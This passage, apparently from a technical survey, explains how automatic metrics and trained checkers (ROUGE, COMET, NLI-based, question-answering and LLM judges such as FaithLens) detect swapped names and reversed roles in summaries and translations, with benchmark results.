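The inversion has a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains the same three words as the reference. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0 because neither "Cole sued" nor "sued Reyes" occurs in the reference. But a ROUGE-2 of 0 doesn't show that a summary is wrong, because the faithful summary in the last row also scores 0, and its ROUGE-1 is lower than the inversion's.

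Even ROUGE-2 falls only slightly when two names are swapped in a text of normal length. A 30-word summary that is identical to its reference matches it on all 29 word pairs. If two one-word names in the summary are not adjacent and neither is the first or last word, each belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after. Swapping the names changes those four pairs, so ROUGE-2 falls only to 25/29, or about 0.86. A harmless change to a few ordinary words could lower the score as much.

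Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, showed the same weakness on Wikipedia introductions. They replaced dates, places and people with others of the same type from the same text. In one example, they swapped the days and cities of Barack Obama's birth and wedding. The altered texts still scored 97.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 94.1 on ROUGE-2.

The paper gives the expected accuracy of these texts as 31, but it defines that figure as the ratio of corrupted facts to all facts, which would make 69% of the facts correct. The ROUGE scores were far too high on either reading.

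### Subject, relation and object

Goodrich and colleagues proposed comparing facts instead of words. They represent each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963). If a summary gives the year as 1961, five of its six words still match the reference, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.83, but the triple does not, so the factual score is 0. They also report a real case in which a summarisation model gave the actor Peter Duryea the birth date of his father, Dan.

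Like the seven-slot rows, triples record roles, but the metric that Goodrich and colleagues built does not use this advantage fully. It compares the summary with a reference, not with the source, and keeps only triples whose subject and relation also occur together in the reference:

factual accuracy = kept triples that match the reference / all kept triples

"Reyes sued Daniel Frost" scores 0 because the reference has a different object for "Reyes sued". The reference has no triple that begins with "Cole sued", so the program discards the inverted triple "Cole sued Reyes" as impossible to verify, and nothing remains to score. The same happens with "Shah sued Cole" and "Cole sued Cole".

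Comparing every triple with those from the source would catch all four errors if the program extracted the facts correctly. The seven-slot checker in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* compares summary and source directly. Without the filter, though, any source fact the extractor misses can make a faithful statement look like an error.

Extraction fails for several reasons:

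- **Wording.** Open extraction, which takes the relation from the text itself, produces (person, born in, town) from one sentence and (town, is the birthplace of, person) from another. The two triples do not match, although they record the same fact.
- **Pronouns.** The creators of *WiRe57* (2018), a hand-made set of 343 extracted facts, had to resolve pronouns or similar phrases in more than half of them.
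- **Extra participants.** One in five of those facts had three arguments, which a simple triple cannot hold.
- **Attribution.** The guidelines for *BenchIE^FL* (2024) warn against reducing "The earth is flat, according to an Apple Valley man" to (the earth, is, flat). That triple presents one man's claim as a fact.

Goodrich and colleagues addressed the wording problem by training models to choose from a fixed list of relations, such as "date of birth". On their altered Wikipedia texts, these models gave scores of 57 to 65, whereas open extraction gave 87. A fixed list works well for biographies, but it can't represent a relation that isn't on it.

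The best extractor found only 61% of the facts in its test data. Its measured precision of 72% was probably an underestimate, because the test labels came from an incomplete database. When human evaluators checked a sample of the facts counted as false for a closely related version of the extractor, they judged 78% to be true. Missed facts are therefore a greater concern than false ones.

Matching triples by similarity makes the method more tolerant of rewording. Katwe and colleagues, for example, accept two triples as a match if their vectors are similar enough. But a triple and its inversion contain the same words and may have similar vectors, so this could reintroduce the original problem.

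### Learned scores in translation

Translation needs a different approach because a correct name may look nothing like the original. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *The Catcher in the Rye*, whose Italian title is *Il Giovane Holden* ("The Young Holden"). Many researchers score translations with COMET, a neural model trained on human ratings, which compares a translation with both the source and a reference.

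Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that the translation metric COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong names and numbers. They generated 100 translations of each sentence and selected the one with the highest average COMET score against the others. If COMET barely penalises wrong names, some of the selected translations will contain them. One changed the name of Algeria's president from "Tebboune" to "Tebboene".

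For translation into German, the personal names in the winning translations overlapped with those in the reference by 54%. The overlap was 62% when translations were selected with chrF++, a simple measure of character and word overlap, and 78% for a second human translation.

A more direct test measured how far COMET's score fell after a single change to a correct translation.

| Replacement | German to English | English to German |
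|---|---|---|
| One number with another | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| One name with another | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| One ordinary noun with another | 0.320 | 0.347 |

The penalty for a wrong noun was therefore about three times the penalty for a wrong name. The penalties were larger when Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations for comparison, but the penalty for a wrong name was still less than half the penalty for a wrong noun.

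They then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that contained altered names or numbers and had lower ratings. The overlap of names in the German winners rose from 54% to 60%, still slightly below the result for chrF++. The improvement may have been limited because the added examples changed only single letters in names, not whole names.

Later versions of COMET detect errors better overall. On *ACES* (2022), which tests for many kinds of translation error, the overall score rose from 12.06 for the 2020 version to 16.31 for the 2022 version, out of a possible 29.1. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) reports that additional training data and labels on individual words raised that score further. These totals do not show how much of the improvement was on names.

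In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested name errors separately from other kinds of error. They kept each translation fixed and had GPT-5.5 replace names in the reference with others of the same type. A reliable scorer should then give the translation a lower score. Two newer learned scorers, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, raised the score in 27% and 23% of cases, compared with averages of 8% and 7% across all seven kinds of corruption.

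In the same test, the altered names supposedly raised the chrF score in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average. That is more than the 40 points it lost when the whole reference was in the wrong language. Replacing a few names could hardly have such a large effect, so this part of the test may contain a fault that also affects the figures for the newer scorers.

M-ETA scores names separately, which avoids relying on a general translation score. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes it as the share of names that a system translates correctly according to a gold standard. In the English–Korean results of *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), GPT-4o had the highest general score (COMET) of 13 models, 0.93, but an M-ETA of only 0.26. The competition combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which for these values is 0.41, well below their ordinary average of 0.60. M-ETA checks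 only the names, so a translation that reversed plaintiff and defendant could still get a perfect score.

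## How do trained checkers and language-model judges test a name in its context?

A checker has to compare who did what in the summary with who did what in the source to detect the error in "Cole sued Reyes". Some checkers judge whether the summary follows from the source, some learn from deliberately damaged sentences, and some answer the same questions from each text. The newest are large language models, or smaller models trained on their output. Each method can catch the swap, but each has a step where it can miss it, usually because all the summary's words occur in the source.

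### Entailment between sentences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. An NLI model assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, and neutral (everything else). A faithful summary should follow from its source, so the obvious test is to use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

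Early versions of this test did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to length, because NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Their method works on pairs of sentences instead:

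1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Compute the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the summary.

In the example, the highest probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. A summary passes if it scores above a threshold, which the researchers set using labelled examples.

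In step 2, the NLI model estimates the probability that "Dana Reyes sued Martin Cole in Leeds on Monday" entails "Cole sued Reyes", and the outcome depends almost entirely on that estimate. The checker catches the inversion if the estimate is 0.03, but if it is 0.95, step 3 keeps that value and the inversion passes.

A standard NLI model from 2019 would probably have let it pass. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. One set of test items swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT, trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, scored 0% on these items, where guessing would give 50%.

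The failures seem to come largely from the training data. MNLI has 2,158 examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and follows from it, but only 261 in which such a hypothesis doesn't follow. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn to handle that half without learning anything about roles. McCoy and colleagues reduced the failures by adding examples like their test items to the training data.

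SummaC's default NLI model was also trained on VitaminC, a collection of closely related, contrasting examples, which should make it rely less on shared words. Laban and colleagues' benchmark scores all unfaithful summaries together, so it doesn't show how much this training helps with swapped roles.

Averaging can hide a correct judgement about one sentence. If a three-sentence summary contains one inversion that scores 0.03 and two faithful sentences that score 0.98 each, the average is 0.66, and whether the summary fails depends on the threshold.

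Checking a sentence against one source sentence at a time can also cause false alarms. "Shah denied Reyes's claim" is faithful to the lawsuit item, but neither source sentence supports it alone because neither mentions both people. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem with fused sentences and tried larger blocks of source text. Blocks of two sentences raised the balanced accuracy of their best version only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

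### One grammatical relation at a time

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, divided the problem further. In their method, DAE, a parser breaks the summary into dependency arcs, each of which links two words and labels the relation between them. "Cole sued Reyes" has two:

- sued → Cole (subject)
- sued → Reyes (object)

A model reads the source and the summary together. For each arc, it joins the vectors of the two words to a vector for the label, then computes the probability that the source supports the relation. The sentence's score is the mean of these probabilities.

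If the model judges the arcs correctly, "Cole sued Reyes" scores close to 0 because both arcs are false. "Shah sued Cole" scores about 0.5, and the low score for the subject arc shows which name is wrong. Goyal and Durrett give examples in which DAE located a wrong pairing of subject and object while a sentence-level NLI model gave the sentence a high score. They also trained both kinds of model on equal amounts of data derived from MNLI and had each choose the faithful sentence from pairs of summary sentences. The arc-based model was right 78.5% of the time and the sentence-level model 68.8%.

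Averaging weakens this test too. "Cole sued Reyes in Leeds on Monday" adds two true relations, the place and the day, which would raise a score near 0 to about 0.5. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if any arc is false, but they used the mean because scoring each sentence by its worst arc gave unstable results.

Judging relations separately can also let a false combination of names through. Suppose a source says that Reyes sued Cole and Cole sued Shah. Both arcs in the false summary "Reyes sued Shah" match the source, because Reyes did sue somebody and somebody did sue Shah. The vectors carry information about the surrounding words, so DAE might still detect the mismatch, but its training data may have trained it to accept such arcs. The researchers labelled that data automatically, using paraphrases. When they labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, the two sets of labels agreed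 82% of the time. When the automatic method wrongly marked an arc as supported, it was usually because the same arc occurred in the source in a different context.

### Training on artificial errors

FactCC, the checker that Kryściński and colleagues introduced, learned from errors that a program had inserted into news sentences. No large set of labelled summaries existed at the time, so they generated one:

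1. Pick a random sentence from a news article and label it correct.
2. Translate it into another language and back, and label the resulting paraphrase correct as well.
3. Make incorrect versions of these sentences by replacing a name, replacing a number or date, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing a negation.
4. Repeat or delete a few random words, so that the checker learns to tolerate clumsy writing.

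The program replaces a name in the sentence with a different name chosen at random from the same article. It groups people, places and institutions together, so it can replace a person's name with a city's. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

The procedure produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT to read a whole article with one sentence and label the sentence consistent or inconsistent. They labelled 503 sentences written by real summarisation systems and tested the model, FactCC, on them. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15%, compared with 51.51% for BERT trained on MNLI.

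A version that also highlights the suspect words caught a real case in which a summary confused two people. The article reported that the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren, according to Angela Moore, his daughter's publicist. The summary said that Moore was at home "enjoying time with his grandchildren".

The method is less suited to inversions. The first sentence of the lawsuit item contains three names (Reyes, Cole and Leeds), and the second sentence adds Shah. Replacing one of the three with any of the others gives nine possible results:

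| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes a place's position, or the reverse | 5 | "Leeds sued Cole" |
| One person fills both roles | 2 | "Cole sued Cole" |
| Shah replaces one of the parties | 2 | "Shah sued Cole" |
| The parties exchange roles | 0 | "Cole sued Reyes" |

Exchanging two names takes two replacements, and the program makes only one. It could reverse a role only in a sentence that names one of the parties, such as by changing "Reyes brought the case" to "Cole brought the case". Most of the nine results are also absurd enough to recognise without the source, so a checker could learn to spot odd sentences instead of comparing the two texts.

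An experiment by Goyal and Durrett shows how narrow such training can be. They trained a version of DAE only on sentences in which a program had swapped random words of the same part of speech. It was 98.5% accurate on new examples of the same kind but only 29.6% accurate on sentences with harmless synonyms, most of which it marked as errors. A version trained on the output of a paraphrasing model was 90.2% accurate on the random swaps and 82.9% accurate on the synonyms.

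Liu and Chen did create true inversions to train their checker of conversation summaries. They swapped two people's names within a summary, for example changing "Reyes sued Cole" to "Cole sued Reyes". They skipped names joined by "and" or "or", where a swap usually makes no difference. In other training examples, they replaced a name with one of the same gender from the conversation, or with a name from elsewhere. The checker, again based on BERT, reached an F1 score of 91% on held-out data. If that data contained the same artificial changes, as seems likely, the score is weak evidence of how well the checker detects errors that models make on their own.

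FactCC also misses the wrong reference in "Reyes sued Cole. She denied the claim." It checks each summary sentence separately, and "She denied the claim" is true if "she" is Shah. The error appears only when the two sentences are read together. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle links between summary sentences. SummaC, which pairs each summary sentence with source sentences, has the same limitation.

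### Asking questions about the summary

Another approach is to ask the same question of both texts and compare the answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a checker called QAGS that works in four steps:

1. Pick names and other noun phrases in the summary as answers.
2. Have a model write questions about the summary that lead to those answers.
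3. Have another model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Measure how many words the two answers share, and average over all questions.

In their example, a summary credits the rugby player Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the article credits Joel Moon. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" exposes the error because the answer is "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary and "Joel Moon" in the article. Asking about the number of matches does not detect it, since the answer is "six matches" in both texts.

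The result for an inversion depends on how much of the summary the question repeats. The table lists possible questions about "Cole sued Reyes in Leeds".

| Question | Answer from the summary | Right answer from the source | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued? | Cole | Reyes | Exposes the inversion |
| Who was sued? | Reyes | Cole | Exposes the inversion |
| Who sued Reyes? | Cole | None | Exposes it only if the model finds no answer |
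| Whom did Cole sue? | Reyes | None | Exposes it only if the model finds no answer |
| Where was the lawsuit? | Leeds | Leeds | Misses the inversion |

The third and fourth questions already contain the mistake. Nobody sued Reyes in the source, so the answering model should report that there is no answer. If it returns the most likely name instead, that may well be "Martin Cole", the other person in the same sentence. That answer overlaps strongly with "Cole", so the checker counts the inverted claim as supported.

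Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) identified this problem in *QAFactEval* and added a rule that sets the score to 0 if the question can't be answered from the source, whatever name the answering model would have guessed. If it can be answered, a model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same compares the source's answer with the phrase originally picked from the summary. Removing the rule for unanswerable questions lowered balanced accuracy on their validation data from 77.5% to 72.1%. The answering model in *QuestEval* (2021) can also report that a question has no answer.

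The rule penalizes faithful statements when the answering model wrongly marks a question as unanswerable. One summary stated that "The band will perform two shows", and the article made clear that the band was Twisted Sister. The model marked "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the statement scored 0. If forced to answer, the model would have named the right band, with a score of 0.80.

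QAFactEval depends heavily on this rule because its questions are long. They average about 17 tokens, compared with about 10 for the alternatives that Fabbri and colleagues tried, and copy most of their words from the summary. For an inversion, it is therefore more likely to generate "Who sued Reyes in Leeds?" than "Who sued?". Long questions still gave the best overall results, probably because they specify the event, whereas "Who sued?" has ten right answers if the source reports ten lawsuits.

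Errors copied into questions also make it hard to tell which words are wrong. The question "Where did Cole sue Reyes?" has no answer in the source, so the checker gives "Leeds" a score of 0 even though the city is right. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, measured this effect in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of faithful phrases when the question contained no error, 82.0% when the question repeated misused content from the source, and 65.4% when it repeated content from outside the source.

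This helps explain why such a checker can be better at rejecting summaries than at locating their errors. If the inversion also makes "Leeds" look wrong, the total score rightly falls further, but a reader who relies on the separate scores will look for a mistake in the city name. In Kamoi and colleagues' tests, simply looking up each word in the source located errors better than QAFactEval or QuestEval. Having people write the questions didn't solve the problem.

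### Checking single claims

Later checkers mostly omit the separate steps for pairing sentences, parsing or writing questions. They take a document and a claim, usually one sentence, and directly estimate

P(faithful | document, claim)

The designers try to improve this estimate mainly through the training data. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, describe four such checkers:

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Main source of training data |
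|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | Existing data from seven language tasks |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | Includes artificial claims that combine several facts |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | Examples written by a large language model |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | Existing NLI data and private data, with written reasoning |

These checkers have no component that compares roles, so whether they catch "Cole sued Reyes" depends on their training. FactCG's examples should help most with claims such as "Shah denied Reyes's claim", which need evidence from two places. ClearCheck writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so a reader may be able to see whether it has confused the parties.

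A summary sentence often makes several claims, and another model can separate them before the check. "Cole sued Reyes in Leeds on Monday" might become "Cole sued Reyes", "The lawsuit was in Leeds" and "The lawsuit was on Monday". The sentence is faithful only if the source supports every claim, so two true details can't offset a false one. But the split must keep both parties in the same claim. If it produced "Cole was involved in a lawsuit" and "Reyes was involved in a lawsuit", both would be true even if Reyes had sued Cole, and the check would miss the error.

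A related step rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself. It could turn "She denied the claim" into "Reyes denied the claim", which a checker can then reject if the source names Shah. But if the rewriting model also sees the source, it might write "Shah denied the claim" and correct the error before the checker can detect it.

Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite or split the claims before ten checkers and language models judged them, and found that neither step made much difference. Splitting raised the average score by at most half a point and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.2, while rewriting never helped. Their tests cover many kinds of error and often start from short claims, so splitting may help more with long sentences about several people.

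### Prompted judges

A general language model can act as a checker without special training. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) starts from one such method, FineSurE, which gives a model the source, the summary and definitions of several kinds of error. The model then judges each sentence, names the type of any error and explains its verdict. If the summary says "Cole sued Reyes" but the source says Reyes sued Cole, a good judge would report an entity error and explain that the names are swapped.

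Alfano and colleagues got better results by submitting one sentence at a time to the judge. This probably helps the judge focus on each claim, but it also removes the context needed to catch a wrong pronoun. If the judge receives only "She denied the claim", it cannot determine whether "she" means Reyes.

Prompted judges are also expensive and can give different verdicts when the prompt changes or the same prompt runs again, according to *Trust but Verify*, a survey of checking methods (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025). One response is MADISSE, in which several models argue for and against a summary's faithfulness. Another, TrueTeacher, uses a large model to label errors in summaries that other models wrote, then trains a smaller checker on those labels. This avoids FactCC's dependence on artificial errors, though the checker also learns any mistakes the large model makes.

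Alfano and colleagues trained a judge on its own verdicts. In their most successful approach, a model rewrites a document so that every sentence contradicts the original, then summarises the altered version faithfully. If the altered lawsuit item states that Cole sued Reyes, the summary "Cole sued Reyes" is fluent but false about the original. The judge checks such summaries along with faithful ones, and the researchers keep only the explanations that led to the expected verdict. They fine-tune the judge on those explanations and repeat the process.

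Unlike FactCC's random replacements, this method can produce clean inversions, but it may not do so often. It can also mislabel examples, since a detail in the altered document may still be true of the original, and Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their labels are correct. Still, the training raised the average balanced accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.1% to 77.4% across tests in seven languages. A Qwen model about ten times as large reached 80.0% without the training.

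### How FaithLens learns to explain its verdicts

FaithLens, which Si and colleagues introduced in December 2025, combines several of these ideas in a checker with 8 billion parameters. It writes its reasoning first, then an explanation for the user and a verdict. The researchers built it by training Llama-3.1-8B in two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for document–claim pairs from public datasets. The researchers kept an example only if it passed three filters:

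- **Correct label.** The large model's verdict had to match the label in the dataset.
- **Useful explanation.** The explanation had to make the small model more confident of the right label.
- **Broad value.** When the small model saw the example as a demonstration, it had to become more confident of the right label on at least half of a varied set of other examples.

The small model then learned to imitate the examples that remained. With the filters, FaithLens used 28,000 training examples in all instead of 52,000.

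The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to the same pair and received a reward for each:

R = R(verdict) + R(explanation) + R(format)

Each term is 0 or 1. The verdict term is 1 if the verdict is right, and the format term is 1 if the answer is laid out as instructed. To score the explanation, the researchers gave it to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B along with the document and the claim. The explanation term is 1 if that model then reached the right verdict.

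Suppose one answer to "Cole sued Reyes" is "Unfaithful, because Reyes brought the case", and another is "Faithful, because the source reports a lawsuit between them". The first would probably score 3 points. The second would score 1 point for its format, and nothing more if it misled the novice. Training makes answers more likely when they score above their group's average, so the model should learn to mention who had which role when that decides the verdict.

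An explanation could earn the reward by merely asserting the right verdict, if that persuades the novice, without identifying the mistake. Still, the reward seems to have improved the explanations. Their average quality score was 90.4 with it and 84.7 without it, though the scores came from GPT-4.1 rather than people.

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 datasets, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. It averaged 86.4, compared with 56.3 for the untrained Llama model and 80.7 for MiniCheck, the best of the four earlier checkers. Removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered the average to 82.6, and removing the filters lowered it to 81.2.

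GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 on the same tests. FaithLens's narrow lead came mainly from two datasets, one of meeting summaries and one of XSum summaries, where it led by 7.4 and 6.3 points. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 datasets, and the two tied on one. Price is the stronger argument for FaithLens. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, against $15.30 for GPT-5.2. The comparison includes no models released in 2026.

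FaithLens only gives a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, and the datasets don't share a set of error types, so the averages don't show how well it detects swapped names. Its explanations, if they name the right parties, could make such errors easier for a person to confirm.

### Long sources

A checker that can't process an entire long source has to divide it or select passages from it. With SummaC's rule of keeping the highest score, longer sources give the checker more chances to be fooled. Suppose an NLI model wrongly accepts a false claim in 1% of sentence pairs, and that these mistakes are independent. A news article of 33 sentences would then support a false claim about 28% of the time, and a report of 200 sentences about 87% of the time:

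1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 0.28

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

These figures exaggerate the danger, because real mistakes are not independent and sentences that don't mention the people concerned are unlikely to cause one. Still, Laban and colleagues found that relying on the highest score made their method sensitive to outliers. The best version of their method sorts all of a claim's scores into 50 ranges and uses a small trained layer to combine the counts.

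Retrieving only the relevant passages reduces the number of comparisons, but it can leave out the evidence for who held which role. For example, a court judgment might introduce Reyes as "the claimant" and Cole as "the defendant" on page 1, and use only those terms afterwards. Page 40 then states that "the claimant withdrew the allegation of fraud". If a summary wrongly reports that Cole withdrew it, a checker needs both pages to detect the error.

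A search for passages similar to the summary sentence will easily find page 40, which uses most of the same words, but may miss page 1, which mentions neither fraud nor a withdrawal. With page 40 alone, the checker can't tell whether Reyes or Cole withdrew the allegation. If it requires clear support, it will reject both the false summary and a correct one that names Reyes. If it rejects only contradictions, it will accept both.

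Lamsiyah and colleagues describe INFUSE, a method that selects context for each summary sentence step by step, aiming to use as little as necessary. It also splits complex sentences into smaller parts. In the court example, INFUSE would work only if its search reached page 1 before stopping. A program could instead replace "the claimant" with "Reyes" throughout the source before dividing it, but any mistake in the replacement would give the checker false evidence.

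Giving a language model the whole judgment avoids having to choose passages, but Wan and colleagues found that the order of the material can still affect the model's accuracy.

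## How reliable are the checkers on entity errors?

On CNN/DailyMail summaries, checkers usually detect invented names more reliably than misplaced ones, and they miss more of the errors that newer summarisation models make. The best checkers now agree with human labels on most claims, but researchers seldom report results for swapped names or reversed roles separately. A checker with a good average score can still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because most of the text it checks is correct.

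### Agreement with human judgement in 2021

Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK partly because nobody could compare existing checkers on common data. They ran each method on their 2,250 summaries and correlated its scores with the share of sentences that annotators judged faithful.

A plain correlation would have been misleading. XSum summaries contain far more errors than CNN/DailyMail summaries and are also shorter and more loosely worded, so a method that responded only to style would seem to detect errors. The researchers therefore used partial correlations, which remove the effect of the dataset and of the summarisation system. With a single confounding factor z, the partial correlation between a method's scores x and the human scores y is

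r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If the raw correlation is 0.5 but both sets of scores correlate at 0.7 with the dataset, the partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from the dataset.

| Method | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
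| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

BERTScore, which matches words in the summary and the article by the similarity of their vectors, did best overall, although it wasn't designed to check faithfulness. But its correlation with human scores was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in those scores. The two question-answering checkers, QAGS and FEQA, did worse than simple word overlap.

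To find out which errors each method detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the method's correlation with human judgments. If the correlation drops, much of the method's agreement with people came from detecting the errors left out.

BERTScore's lead came mainly from errors that a reader can't verify in the article, such as invented details. It helped little with errors inside a single event, the group that includes swapped names. FactCC did best on that group, which also accounted for most of QAGS's small correlation. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, correlated negatively with such errors. On pronouns and links between statements, DAE did best and FactCC was close to zero, even though its training data included swapped pronouns.

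The experiment doesn't measure swapped names separately, because it groups them with wrong verbs and dates. It does show why a single ranking is a poor guide, since the top method ranked first mostly by detecting a different kind of error.

### Errors by newer summarisers

Tang and colleagues asked whether checkers had improved only at detecting mistakes that newer systems no longer make. They combined nine sets of human-labelled summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The table gives results on CNN/DailyMail in balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

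| Checker | Older systems | Early transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC, untrained version | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT, direct verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT, step-by-step reasoning | 66.7% | 60.4% | 49.7% |

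On CNN/DailyMail, the five specialised checkers scored about 10 points lower on average on summaries from the newest group of systems than on those from the oldest. Four ways of prompting ChatGPT, two of which the table omits, scored about 16 points lower. Tang and colleagues attribute the fall to obvious faults in the older summaries, such as repetition. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from those older systems, so an average over the whole set would mostly measure how well the checkers catch outdated errors. Scores did not fall consistently on XSum.

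They also measured how often each checker rejected summaries that contained only one type of error. The relevant category, noun-phrase errors, covers wrong names and other wrong nouns. The table splits it into in-source (intrinsic) and out-of-source (extrinsic) errors.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail, in-source | CNN/DailyMail, out-of-source | XSum, in-source | XSum, out-of-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
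| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.1% |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.8% | 76.4% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| QuestEval | 62.8% | 72.3% | 33.2% | 40.6% |
| ChatGPT, direct verdict | 56.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
| ChatGPT, step-by-step reasoning | 54.1% | 61.8% | 83.2% | 77.2% |

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine methods caught more out-of-source errors than in-source ones. On XSum, six of the eight methods with results caught more in-source errors. This may be because XSum summaries reword the article so heavily that a word missing from the article is weaker evidence of an error.

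These figures are hit rates, the share of wrong summaries that a checker rejects. They leave out the false-alarm rate, the share of faithful summaries it rejects. This omission makes the two ChatGPT rows look impressive on XSum. Most of those XSum summaries came from the two older groups, on which ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 61%. With a hit rate of about 80%, it must have rejected roughly 60% to 80% of the faithful summaries.

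### One planted error at a time

Model-written summaries often contain several errors, which makes it hard to tell which one a checker detected. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in BUMP, a dataset of 889 minimal pairs, each with a human-written summary and a copy containing one planted error.

They scored checkers in two ways. The first is the share of pairs in which the altered summary gets the lower score. The second is AUC, which also compares altered summaries with faithful summaries of other articles. Suppose a checker gives one faithful summary 0.9 and its altered version 0.8, and another faithful summary 0.6 and its altered version 0.4. It orders both pairs correctly, but the first altered summary (0.8) scores above the second faithful one (0.6), so no threshold can separate the faithful summaries from the altered ones. One of the four possible comparisons is wrong, which makes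 the AUC 0.75.

The table covers entity errors that people wrote on request, 128 of them in-source and 115 out-of-source.

| Method | Pairs in right order, in-source | Pairs in right order, out-of-source | AUC, in-source | AUC, out-of-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 93.0% | 97.4% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | 91.4% | 90.4% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DAE | 88.3% | 93.9% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| QuestEval | 82.8% | 87.0% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
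| SummaC | 75.8% | 79.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-2 | 65.6% | 86.1% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FactCC | 61.7% | 59.1% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

BARTScore is the probability that a BART summariser assigns to the summary given the article. It was the best method for choosing the more faithful of two versions, so it would be useful for picking among drafts. Its AUC was much lower because the probability also depends on the article and the wording. A user with only one summary would do better with QAFactEval.

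ROUGE-2, which here compared the summary with the article, had the widest gap between the two kinds of error. An invented name adds word pairs that the article lacks, but a name taken from the article may not add any. The gap was small or absent for the better checkers.

Ma and colleagues also let a second group of people insert any error they liked. On these edits, QAFactEval's AUC for entity errors was 0.65 in-source and 0.75 out-of-source. The freely chosen errors seem to have been subtler than those made to instructions. In a summary about a couple who love the 1960s, a person following instructions replaced the name Claire Nugent with Tim Horton, and 11 of the 12 methods scored the altered version lower than the original. When someone in the second group changed a record player to a black and white television, only four methods gave the altered version a lower score.

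As that example shows, "entity" in BUMP covers the subject or object of a verb, whether or not it is a name. Other edits changed a sum of money or turned an elevator shaft into a staircase. The in-source figures are still among the closest we have to a test of swapped names, but they count substitutions and role inversions together.

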